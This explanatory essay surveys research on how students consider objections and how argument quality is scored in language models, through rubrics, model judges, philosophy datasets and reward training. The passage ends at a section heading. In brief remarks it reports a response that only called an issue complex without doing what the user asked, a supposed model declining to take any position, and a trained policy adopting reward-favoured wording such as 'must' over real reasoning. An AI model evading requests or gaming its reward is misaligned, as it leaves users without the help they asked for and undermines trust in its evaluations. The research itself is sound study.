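Students sometimes omit objections even when they can think of some. *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation* (Wolfe and Britt, 2008) reports an experiment in which 86 students at Miami University in Ohio wrote about a proposal to make every student there take two years of mathematics. They could read eight short web pages in favour of the proposal and eight against. The researchers told each student which side to defend, and counted an essay as one-sided only if it never mentioned the other side.

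Half the students could read as many or as few pages as they liked, and 50% of them wrote one-sided essays. The other half were told to read enough to get a balanced understanding of the issue, and 27.5% of their essays were one-sided. Students in both groups read most of the pages on each side, so the ones who wrote one-sided essays had generally seen the opposing reasons but left them out, and many hadn't put them in their notes either.

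The balanced instructions helped only students who were defending the side they agreed with. Nearly all the students disliked the proposal. Among those arguing against it, the share of one-sided essays fell from 56% to 11%, but among those arguing for it, the share was 43% with either set of instructions. Wolfe and Britt conclude that the main problem is that students misunderstand what an argument is. When asked what makes a good argument, students who had left out the other side were about twice as likely as the others to mention facts, which suggests they thought the side with more facts wins.

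In a second experiment, 84 students kept a booklet of all 16 arguments beside them as they wrote. Some first read a paragraph called "Know the Opposition", which told them to include the other side and explained how to rebut it or concede points to it. Reading it made no difference. Wolfe and Britt suggest that the booklet, which had "Arguments Pro and Con" in its title, had already reminded the students who would respond to a reminder. About a third of the essays were still one-sided.

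Another paragraph, "More Than Just the Facts", explained that facts alone don't make an argument but didn't cover opposing views. Students who did well on questions from a law-school admission test mentioned the other side in 71% of essays after reading it, compared with 45% without it. Students who did badly mentioned it in 57% of essays after reading the paragraph, compared with 90% without it. The groups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, without the paragraph, the weaker reasoners mentioned the other side about twice as often as the stronger ones. Wolfe and Britt think some of the weaker reasoners were too quick to accept opposing claims as facts. One granted that the requirement would make a Miami degree more valuable, when a more skilful writer might have asked for evidence. Counting mentions would rank this student above a classmate who left the claim out because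 it was doubtful.

### Better answers and changed conclusions

In the second experiment, Wolfe and Britt classified how students responded to opposing reasons. A student could rebut a reason, concede part of it before rebutting the rest, or dismiss it, for example by calling it nonsense and moving on. Of the students who mentioned the other side, 84% offered a rebuttal. Only two students in the experiment conceded a point and left it standing. Wolfe and Britt had found a similar pattern in an earlier study of 35 published essays. Nearly all mentioned the other side, usually to rebut it, and fewer than 5% conceded a point without a rebuttal.

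These categories describe what kind of response a student made, so a bad rebuttal counts the same as a good one. Wolfe and Britt also scored the overall quality of the essays in the first experiment, where students with the balanced instructions averaged 42.3 points and the others 40.7. However, the scoring gave extra weight to opposing claims, so some of this small gain comes from more students mentioning them.

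Nussbaum and Schraw (2007), in *Promoting Argument-Counterargument Integration in Students' Writing*, look for "integration", which means combining the reasons on both sides into a final position. Refuting an objection is a weak form of integration because it usually leaves the writer defending their original position. Writers integrate more fully when they weigh a proposal's costs against its benefits, or change the proposal so that an objection no longer applies. For example, someone convinced that compulsory calculus would stop some students from graduating might instead support a choice between calculus and statistics.

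Students' goals seem to affect how they treat the other side. *Do Goals Affect the Structure of Students' Argumentative Writing Strategies?* finds that students who had a more elaborate goal wrote more persuasive essays, and responded more to other standpoints, than students who had a general goal.

Changing the purpose of a discussion may help more. In *Arguing to Agree*, Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015) had students discuss an issue with someone who disagreed, either to reach a consensus or to persuade. Those who sought consensus were more likely to reconcile opposing claims with their own position in their writing, and to use claims their partners had introduced. Felton and colleagues warn teachers against relying too much on persuasion to teach argument. In *The role of argumentative discourse goals in mitigating my-side bias*, Felton and Crowell (2017) reexamined the dialogues for an explanation,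 then made the same comparison with expert arguers. The benefit of seeking consensus fits the disappointing results of the debate class, although it may depend on having a partner who can object to a bad summary of their view.

There is little evidence that opposing reasons change people's conclusions. Wolfe and Britt asked students for their opinion of the mathematics requirement before reading, after reading and after writing, and nearly all of them opposed it throughout. This is weak evidence about students in general, because the researchers deliberately chose a proposal that almost nobody would like. In Perkins's fairer test, three of 20 students reversed their position, but nobody judged whether those three, or the other 17, ended up with the view their reasons best supported.

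### A rubric with a criterion for opposing reasons

Andrade directly tested whether students argue better when given a rubric whose criteria include considering objections. In the 1996–97 school year, 242 eighth graders in nine classes at two California schools wrote three essays, about a month apart. Before each essay, some classes received a rubric and spent less than 40 minutes going over it. The other classes did the same assignments without one. All students were supposed to write two drafts.

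The first essay was persuasive. Students had to argue in five paragraphs for or against the state law that keeps children in education until they are 16. One criterion, "Considers reasons against the claim", had four levels:

- **4:** discusses opposing reasons thoroughly and explains why the claim is valid anyway
- **3:** discusses them but leaves out important ones, or doesn't explain why the claim still stands
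- **2:** acknowledges that such reasons exist without explaining them
- **1:** gives none

This criterion is better than one that only checks whether a student mentions an objection, because a phrase like "some people disagree" earns at most a 2. But a student who found an opposing reason convincing and said so couldn't earn a 4, because the top level requires the student's claim to hold up against the objection.

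The rubric had no measurable effect on this essay. After allowing for earlier grades, test scores, teacher and school, the two groups differed by less than a thousandth of a point on the four-point scale. Andrade offers several explanations. Only one of the eight teachers had used rubrics before, the wording was hard for students to follow, and several teachers said three days was too short for writing and revising. She scored only 106 essays, 30 of them from students without the rubric, and calculates that a sample this size had a 31% chance of detecting a small effect.

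The result is also an average over seven criteria, including grammar and organisation. If the rubric had raised every student's score for opposing reasons by one point and changed nothing else, the average would have risen by only a seventh of a point. So Andrade's experiment shows that handing out this rubric didn't noticeably improve the essays as a whole, but it doesn't show that the criterion for opposing reasons failed.

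On the second essay, about a journey, students with the rubric did score higher, by about half a point, though Andrade could use only 37 essays, all from one school. The rubric's criteria included a lesson learned from the journey, and she noticed that students often tacked one on at the end. One boy described sneaking into a cinema with a friend, getting caught and being let off with a warning, then wrote that he had "learned a valuable lesson that day". In the scorers' version of the rubric, the lesson had to run through the whole essay to earn the top mark of 4, but a tacked-on lesson could still earn 3.

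The rubric made no overall difference on the third essay, which was historical fiction at one school and an account of a personal challenge at the other. Girls who had the rubric scored about 0.3 points lower than girls who didn't, but the gap could be due to chance. The assignment also came when many students were busy with graduation requirements.

About three weeks later, Andrade asked the students how teachers decide whether an essay deserves an A or a B. Those who had received rubrics mentioned more of the criteria, especially word choice. The criteria that only they mentioned did not include considering opposing reasons. By then several months had passed since the persuasive essay, and the later rubrics had no such item, so the students may have forgotten it.

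Wider research on rubrics is more encouraging, at least for older students. Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jönsson found in *The use of scoring rubrics for formative assessment purposes revisited* (2013) that giving university students rubrics usually helped even without training. In schools, the effects were typically small, partial or unclear unless the teaching lasted several weeks. Andrade's results fit this pattern. University students may be better at using criteria to plan and check their own work, or their courses may give them more practice in what the criteria describe.

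Published studies of university rubrics almost always report benefits, whatever the quality of the rubric. This is a reason for caution, because bad criteria seem unlikely to help as much as good ones. Many of these studies may mainly show that students score better when they know what the scorer wants, which is consistent with Torrance's complaint about criteria compliance. However, the critics' evidence of harm comes largely from individual teachers' experience, and few experiments have tested for harm.

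### Prompts and habits

Hardly any of this research tests students later, or on a task with no prompt or rubric. Perkins tested students at the end of each course, Wolfe and Britt tested them in a single session, and Andrade's students received a new rubric with every new essay. Studies that checked whether gains carry over to other tasks found mixed results. Writing an imaginary dialogue instead of an essay can help students see that a question has several sides, but in one experiment the benefit mostly disappeared when they then wrote a television script.

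*Learning to Use Benefit-Cost Arguments* (Nussbaum and Putney, 2020) describes a more hopeful case. An undergraduate learned to weigh costs against benefits and to suggest changes that would reduce the costs, then did the same on a new topic without being told to. He had also taken part in many ethical discussions, studied ethical theory and answered critical questions on diagrams of the arguments, and the researchers think all this may have contributed. The study followed only this one student, and he had far more training than a list of criteria would provide.

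In *Beyond Abilities*, Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993) say that a disposition to think well has three parts: the ability itself, an inclination to use it, and sensitivity to the occasions that call for it. This helps explain why prompted and unprompted performance differ so much. The interview experiment shows that students could find opposing reasons, but not that they would notice when to look for them, because the interviewer told them when. Andrade put opposing reasons in her rubric to remind students of something they could do but didn't think of doing.

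Aristotle thought people acquire a virtue by practising it repeatedly, but few of these experiments involve enough repetition to test that. The short course comes closest, with 16 lessons of practice. Its students then considered the other side without being asked, but nobody checked whether they still did so a year later with a different teacher.

The researchers also mostly told students what to do, and participants in Perkins's and Wolfe and Britt's studies received the same payment or course credit however well they argued. This resembles putting an instruction in a model's prompt. Reinforcement learning involves far more repetition and ties a reward to every attempt, so it could build a stronger habit, good or bad, than any of these courses did.

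## How are argumentative virtues scored in language models?

Perkins and Andrade could have people read every essay in their experiments because there were at most a few hundred. Reinforcement learning produces far too many texts for that, so developers usually have another language model score them. Some developers tell it to look for words such as "however". Others tell it to judge whether an objection really weakens the view it attacks, which is closer to what a philosophy teacher does and much harder to get right.

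### Where the four virtues fit

People scored arguments for research well before language models could. In 2017, Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of argument quality. *What Pulls the Strings?* (2025), a study of arguments among software developers, describes it as by far the most extensive such taxonomy. It has three main dimensions. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. It is effective if it persuades its audience, which depends on factors such as credibility, emotional appeal, clarity and arrangement. It is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience accepts.

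The taxonomy doesn't mention charity or distinctions by name. Going by the definitions in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), the four virtues fit roughly as follows:

| Virtue | Nearest dimension | What the dimension leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated objections | Global sufficiency: the argument adequately rebuts foreseeable counterarguments | Conceding a sound objection, or narrowing the thesis to meet it |
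| Clear thesis | Clarity and arrangement | Whether any sensible person would deny the thesis |
| Charitable reconstruction | Global acceptability: the audience accepts which arguments the writer considers and how the writer states them | Whether the restatement is faithful |
| Precise distinctions | None, though clarity comes closest | Whether the distinction changes the answer |

Global acceptability is a particularly poor measure of charity because it depends on the audience, and an audience that already despises the other side may accept a caricature of it.

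Even the dimensions that fit are hard to score. Three experts, all co-authors of the original paper, rated a collection of online arguments from 1 to 3 on all 15 dimensions (the three main ones, their parts, and overall quality). *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge trained to imitate one of these experts would often disagree with the other two.

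Later researchers made the task easier by asking for fewer scores. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) describes a collection of 5,285 arguments for which people rated only overall quality and the three main dimensions, using the finer ones as guiding questions. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has language models compare pairs of arguments on the same three dimensions. This is sensible for research on argument quality in general, but it merges the one dimension that closely matches anticipating objections into a broader score for reasonableness.

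Scoring can also either reward excellence or penalise faults. The survey *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024) found that about two-thirds of the relevant work concerned the qualities of an ideal argument. The rest concerned minimum requirements, including avoiding faults such as fallacies. AI researchers have also tended to focus on excellence, and their rubrics mostly list things to include.

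### Counting signs of balance

The simplest approach is to look for the words people use when they consider another view. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes a measure close to this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to know whether a model treats opposing political camps alike. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the requests in each pair coming from opposite political sides. Some requests call for a persuasive essay, some for an assessment of the evidence, and some for a funny story.

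Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures. For "even-handedness", it compared the depth, engagement and evidence in the two responses. For "opposing perspectives", it judged whether a response acknowledged the other side through qualifications, caveats or uncertainty, such as "however" and "although" statements, and whether it presented opposing views straightforwardly. The third measure was refusals.

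Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, xAI's Grok 4 in 34% and Meta's Llama 4 in 31%. (Anthropic originally published 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected it eleven days later.) These figures measure how often a model mentioned the other side, not whether it chose a serious objection or described it fairly. The College Board tells its exam readers not to reward "While some may argue that..." on its own, but a response containing that phrase could well count as acknowledging an opposing perspective here.

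A higher percentage isn't always better. Someone who requests a persuasive essay or a joke may not want caveats. A model that acknowledges opposing views also doesn't necessarily treat the sides equally. Grok 4 and Llama 4 scored almost the same on opposing perspectives, but Grok 4 scored 96% on even-handedness and Llama 4 only 66%.

The measure is better than most of the classroom experiments in one respect. Many of the requests don't ask for the other side, so the results give some evidence of what models do unprompted. But they don't isolate the effect of training. Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, which told them to represent several perspectives where people lack a consensus. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without a system prompt.

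To see how much the scores depended on the grader, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on about 92% of individual pairs and with Opus 4.1 on about 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. For opposing perspectives, Anthropic gives only the correlation between graders' overall scores for the tested models. Sonnet 4.5's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with GPT-5's and 0.89 with Opus 4.1's. Both were lower than for even-handedness, where the correlations were 0.86 with GPT-5 and above 0.99 with Opus 4.1.

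High agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because graders can agree by counting the same superficial features, which was Mabry's complaint about essay readers. They can also agree most of the time while one of them has a systematic weakness. In an appendix, Anthropic examines the largest disagreement, which concerned Llama 4, and reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one only said that the issue was complex and that people saw it differently, without doing what the user wanted. The Claude graders gave such pairs lower scores.

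### Rewarding a fair-minded character

Anthropic also rewards something like fair-mindedness in training, but it describes this separately from the evaluation. Its "character training" uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that come closer to a set of traits written in the first person. Traits used since early 2024 include trying to "understand and explain different perspectives with nuance" and answering so that nobody could tell whether the model was conservative or liberal.

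The opposing-perspectives score measures finished models, and Anthropic doesn't say it has ever used the score as a reward. The results therefore don't show what happens when a developer rewards a model for presenting opposing perspectives. They also don't show how well the trait rewards work, because Anthropic didn't compare models trained with and without them. Anthropic calls character training experimental and regularly revises the traits.

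Several of the traits concern restraint more than argument. One has the model discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without giving personal opinions. This is reasonable for a product with users of every political persuasion, but it conflicts with the virtue of stating a clear thesis. A model that learned it too broadly might survey three theories of free will and decline to say whether any of them works.

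### Criteria written by philosophers

If someone has worked out beforehand which considerations matter, a judge can look for those instead of signs of balance. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 people with a background in moral philosophy identify the considerations that mattered in 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, for instance about whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI has to decide how to act, for instance whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

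Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. The largest group concerns identifying the relevant considerations. Others concern weighing them against one another, reasoning clearly, giving useful guidance and avoiding harmful advice. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 to 3, with fewer than a tenth given negative weights, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. A model judge then marks each criterion yes or no.

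People can answer yes-or-no questions about specific points fairly consistently. When two human experts marked the same responses, their agreement was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement on Wachsmuth's dimensions was measured with a slightly different statistic, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people agree more about whether an answer mentions something than about how good it is. Chiu and colleagues chose the open model GPT-oss-120b as the judge. It matched the human verdicts almost as well as GPT-5 did, at about an eightieth of the cost.

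They also tested whether the criteria favoured one conclusion. Experts wrote careful analyses of 30 dilemmas, and other experts then argued for the opposite choice in each. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference well within chance. So a rubric can be specific about the considerations in a case without favouring one answer. The scores also show that a good analysis of about 500 words can fall far short of full marks.

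Chiu and colleagues mainly scored models' private reasoning, although for the closed models they generally had only summaries of it. The models met about 48% of the criteria for weighing considerations and 81% of those for avoiding harm. A model can avoid giving harmful advice by saying very little, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean the models are better at avoiding harm than at reasoning. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it should give a balanced analysis covering several ethical frameworks, while a much smaller Qwen model actually set out possible solutions and their consequences.

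Length also raised scores, since longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families, smaller models outscored the largest, perhaps because they spelled out more. Chiu and colleagues added a second score that adjusts for length, and on that score the largest models led in most families. This makes it hard to say which models reason better about morality, since the answer depends on whether one values thoroughness or brevity.

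### Were the philosophers' criteria too strict?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the low scores reflect the test more than the models. The philosophers had written lists of considerations, while the models had written open-ended answers. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics too, and checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them. The rubrics from three leading models included between 84% and 89% of those points.

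This is good evidence that the models can identify the relevant considerations. But four small models did nearly as well, at 81% to 86%, although their open-ended answers had scored only 54% to 58%. Either small models have about as much ethical knowledge as large ones, or listing many considerations is too easy a task to reveal the difference. Zhu and Lazar say that moral reasoning isn't just listing as many considerations as possible.

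The models' rubrics also contained points that the philosophers had left out. Even in 100 dilemmas chosen because they seemed to have the most points found only in the human rubrics, points found only in the models' rubrics were more than twice as common. Most of the surplus concerned general good practice. "Connect reasoning to conclusion" appeared as a model-only point 816 times and as a human-only point 102 times, and balanced framing 597 times against 103. The models' and human rubrics had about the same number of unique points on consequences, harm and benefit. Points about balanced framing would suit almost any dilemma, and when Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on general criteria like these, it did worse than with criteria written for each prompt.

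Zhu and Lazar's most important finding is that rewording the benchmark's criteria to follow its own rule raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3. The experts were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever line of argument they took. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 of the criteria against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. This process changed 44% of them.

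If the philosophers' criteria tied answers to one line of argument, the original scores were unfairly low. But the new scores barely distinguish between models. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The rewriting may have removed some of what made the criteria demanding. In a separate comparison of human and model criteria that made the same moral point, Zhu and Lazar noticed that the human version often required an answer to mention a consideration and explain how it affected the overall reasoning. Such an explanation is hard to give without thinking, but they regard asking for both as putting two requirements into one criterion, which the instructions forbade.

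Applying the rewritten criteria to analyses of known quality could settle the matter. Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately poor and middling analyses of the 30 dilemmas, and the original criteria distinguished these from good ones. If the rewritten criteria did this equally well, Zhu and Lazar's optimism would be much better supported. They accept that such rubrics can't show whether an answer is logically valid or whether its recommendation follows from the rest.

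### Does the objection work?

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues score something narrower than a whole answer, namely how much damage an objection does. The September 2025 version of their dataset has 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics. Models wrote about half the critiques. Human experts rated each one from 0 to 1 in several respects:

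- **Centrality:** how much it would hurt the position if the claims under attack were false
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims
- **Correctness:** how much of what it says is true
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down what it means
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing to the criticism

They also rated whether it kept to a single issue, and gave an overall score.

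Centrality is roughly the proportion by which a position would weaken if the claim under attack were false. Suppose a position says that X and Y are independent, that each is 50% likely, and that either would be enough to make Z true. Z is then 75% likely. If a critic shows that X is false, the probability of Z falls by a third, to 50%, so attacking X has a centrality of about 1/3. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. The raters often disagreed about how to divide a critique's merit between the two, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product.

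One of their examples shows how much a judge can miss. Philosophers have long debated whether any argument can get from claims about what is the case to a claim about what someone ought to do. The position is that one can:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the argument is valid but fails to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought" because its first premise already contains an "ought". The word appears there only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thought that nobody ever ought to do anything could accept the premise without contradiction. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

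Another critique begins in almost the same way but identifies the second premise as the problem. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a claim about what people ought to do, so the argument contained an "ought" from the start. The same experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. It acknowledged that the first premise merely describes a belief, but still claimed that the premise "smuggles in" normative content. It also praised the opening concession as a sign that the critic understood the position. Both critiques make that concession, and both are clear, short and confident, so a judge can tell them apart only by working out what each premise commits someone to.

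To compare a model's ratings with an expert's, Cooper and colleagues calculate a weighted error. Writing Δ for the difference between the two ratings, the error for a reasonably clear critique is

$$L = 0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

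Opus 4's ratings of the bad critique differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness. Weighted by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, these differences add up to an error of 0.73, one of its largest. Its average error was 0.24.

The rating instructions address many tricks that essay readers complain about. A critique scores low if it only expresses disagreement, such as replying to "10% isn't many" that 10% is quite a lot. Appeals to what most philosophers think add nothing to a critique's strength, and neither does a remark that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" unless the critic says which complexities and why they matter.

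Cooper and colleagues' raters also penalise straw men. Suppose someone argues that perfect memory makes AI agents potentially very dangerous, and a critic describes an agent that remembers a lot and is harmless. The example refutes the stronger claim that memory always makes an agent dangerous, which the person didn't make, so the critique gets a very low centrality score. When a position is ambiguous, raters give the most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique fares worst, so a critic can't do well by choosing the reading that is easiest to attack. This rule is close to Govier's moderate charity.

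### Do the experts agree?

According to the dataset's announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, rating a single critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, so it is important to know whether other people would have given similar scores.

To find out, between four and six people independently rated the same 52 critiques, though two didn't finish. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and were told to change a rating only in response to a reason, never just because others disagreed. By the error measure above, their ratings were between 0.08 and 0.13 from the group's final average before the meetings, and between 0.06 and 0.07 from it afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away.

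The comparison slightly favours the humans, because each person's ratings counted towards the final average and GPT-5's didn't. A comparison without this problem gives a similar result. On 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper rated, Oesterheld's average error against Cooper's first ratings was 0.14, and GPT-5's was 0.21. GPT-5 was clearly worse than an expert, but closer to one than the Aunt Dahlia example might suggest.

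Most of the large disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true came to agree closely about how strong the critique was. This is some of the best evidence for the dataset's basic assumption that people can agree on how strong an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion.

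Three large disagreements between raters remained. One was over a critique of the view that only active interference by other people can make someone unfree. The objection was that if one person is born without legs and the government removes another's at birth, it would be strange to call only the second unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how strange the raters found this. Another disagreement was over a critique of a plan for forced ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods, which objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing the plan would already have taken this into account.

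The raters were also a small group with shared interests, and several had worked on the project together. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more, particularly over intuitions. Equally careful Kantians and Thomists could give quite different scores to an objection that rests on what seems strange.

In their critiques, models sometimes seemed to make a correct point "by accident", then went on in a way that showed they hadn't understood it. Experts disagreed about how much credit to give. A correct objection is worth something if the aim is to judge the text, however the model arrived at it, but the muddled explanation is better evidence of whether the model argues well. An expert who knows the subject can also easily read a good objection into a vague one. Cooper and colleagues suggest using positions that only a fairly detailed critique could refute.

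### Newer models and better judges

The dataset has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines it with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest combined score, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because even experts disagree with one another. For the critiques alone, they estimate a ceiling of about 85, and the best model was still well below that. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues expected models to start reaching the ceiling in about a year.

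Less capable judges have the more specific weakness of overrating bad critiques written by models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports results for Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, on critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before any extra training, Qwen gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques in this group and 10% of the human-written ones. It may have scored fluent, confident prose as if it were good argument. Another possible reason for the gap is that Cooper and colleagues deliberately included some model-written critiques that earlier judges had overrated.

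After training on the expert ratings, the judge gave none of these critiques such a high score. It still outperformed the untrained version when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't simply learned to recognise certain phrases. It is therefore a more plausible source of rewards than a judge that looks for "however", although nobody had yet tried to fool it.

All these results are about judging other people's arguments, and a model could do that very well but still write one-sided essays. The dataset can also test a model's own writing. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another rates it after seeing several critiques of the same position with their expert scores. Cooper and colleagues say this gives fairly accurate ratings, but they don't yet include it in the index. Other researchers have begun to use the ratings to check models trained for unrelated purposes,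 as in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). In that study, most of one model's responses reached the length limit in the middle of reasoning, so the researchers reran the test with a higher limit.

### Virtues without a good measure

Anticipating objections is the best measured of the four virtues, although no single test covers all of it. Johnson called the choice of objections uncharted territory, and ratings for centrality and strength are an advance because they separate objections that threaten a position from those that don't. But the dataset has no replies to its critiques, so the ratings can't show whether a writer would answer a good objection well or give up the thesis when no answer is available.

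A clear thesis is easy to detect but harder to evaluate. Cooper and colleagues' clarity score is stricter than the AP exam's thesis point, because a critique loses marks if a careful reader can't tell what it implies. But the score applies to objections, and it wouldn't show that an essay had defended a claim nobody denies.

There is no good measure of charitable reconstruction. Centrality penalises a critic for attacking a claim that isn't part of the position, but a critic can avoid that by quoting one sentence and never reconstructing the argument. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test, which would test charity if supporters of each view judged the results. None of Anthropic's three measures uses such judges. A model could write equally long, equally well-evidenced defences of two parties' policies without either party recognising its own reasons in them.

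Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* They took arguments for the main ethical theories from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, wrote out the premises and conclusions, and had experts discard about a third as unsuitable. They treat reconstructing these arguments as a test of moral reasoning, and it is a useful test of whether a model can set out the steps from premises to a conclusion. But encyclopedia authors have already stated the arguments carefully and sympathetically, so the test leaves out the hardest part of charity; a model that can reconstruct Kant's case from a good summary might still misrepresent an angry letter, for example.

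Precise distinctions have much the same problem. A judge can easily see that an essay distinguishes two senses of "blame", but none of the three approaches checks whether the distinction matters to the dispute. The nearest work is by Drucker and Mahowald, who had one copy of a model propose counterexamples to a definition and another repair the definition, over thousands of rounds and 20 concepts. Human experts rejected many of the counterexamples as invalid. A distinction drawn to avoid an invalid counterexample is unnecessary, however precise its wording, so a judge that can't recognise invalid counterexamples will sometimes reward such distinctions.

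## Does rewarding good argument improve a model's judgment?

Developers who reward good argument usually hope that a model that argues well will also judge well, so that when someone asks which of two options is right, its answer follows from the considerations that matter. Judgment is hard to test on questions without an answer key, but some faults are still visible, such as a verdict that changes depending on which option the user listed first or which party to a quarrel is telling the story.

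The most direct test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas, rewarding it for the quality of its arguments, and then tested its judgment on other material. The model became more decisive, but its judgment mostly stayed the same or got slightly worse.

### A tournament of arguments

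The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, picked out situations in the novels where two values conflict and translated each into logical formulas, one for the circumstances and one for each of two duties. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tested whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both. For example, a man with no legal way to get food can steal bread for a starving child or obey the law, but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. Without this check, the model being trained might have earned rewards by proposing an easy compromise.

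Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, each with instructions to resolve it strictly through one approach to ethics: Kantian, utilitarian, virtue, care or social contract. The policy, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each of the 780 prompts. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of answers to each prompt. It compared each pair in both orders, because model judges can be swayed by which text comes first. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

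In each comparison, the judge thought through the 15 dimensions of Wachsmuth's taxonomy and named a winner on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. Only the overall verdict affected the reward. To convert the verdicts into numbers, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues assumed that each answer $i$ has a strength $s_i$ and beats answer $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}$$

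Setting $\nu$ greater than 1 allows for ties. Two equally strong answers each win with probability $1/(1+\nu)$ and otherwise tie. The reward was an answer's estimated strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others in its group. As usual, only the comparison within the group mattered, so an answer could do well just by being the best of a bad group.

The researchers also compared the judge's picks with crowdsourced quality ratings for 15,000 pairs of short human-written arguments. The small judge picked the same argument regardless of order for about two-thirds of the pairs, and 78.5% of those picks matched the human preference. Agreement was little better than chance when people rated the two arguments almost equally, and 93% when they strongly preferred one. The 31B model matched people only slightly more often, at 80.4%, but the order affected its picks much less.

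The judge could recognise a good argument written by a person. But nobody rated the policy's answers, which were much longer and all came from the same model.

### More "must", less "because"

The policy worked through the dilemmas twice, so the researchers could compare its earlier and later answers to the same prompts. "Must" and "should" were 24% to 49% more common in the later answers, depending on the ethical approach. "Because" fell by more than a fifth under four of the five approaches and hardly changed under the fifth. "Even if" and "no matter" fell by 30% to 50%. In one early answer, the model wrote that a person has unconditional worth because they can give the moral law to themselves. It wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality" in a later answer to the same prompt.

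This was a change of style, not a shift to one ethical theory. Most features changed in the same direction under every approach, and Kantian vocabulary became rarer in answers to the Kantian prompts. The reward explains at least part of the change. Among answers to the same prompt, the use of "must" and "should" correlated with higher rewards more strongly than any other measured feature.

The decline of "even if" is odd. The overall verdicts correlated more strongly with the verdicts on dialectic (0.94) than with those on logic (0.68) or rhetoric (0.53). Dialectic is the part of the taxonomy that includes rebutting foreseeable counterarguments, so the reward might have been expected to produce more concessions. But a writer can answer an objection without using the words "even if", so the counts don't prove that the model stopped answering objections.

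### Decisive and easily led

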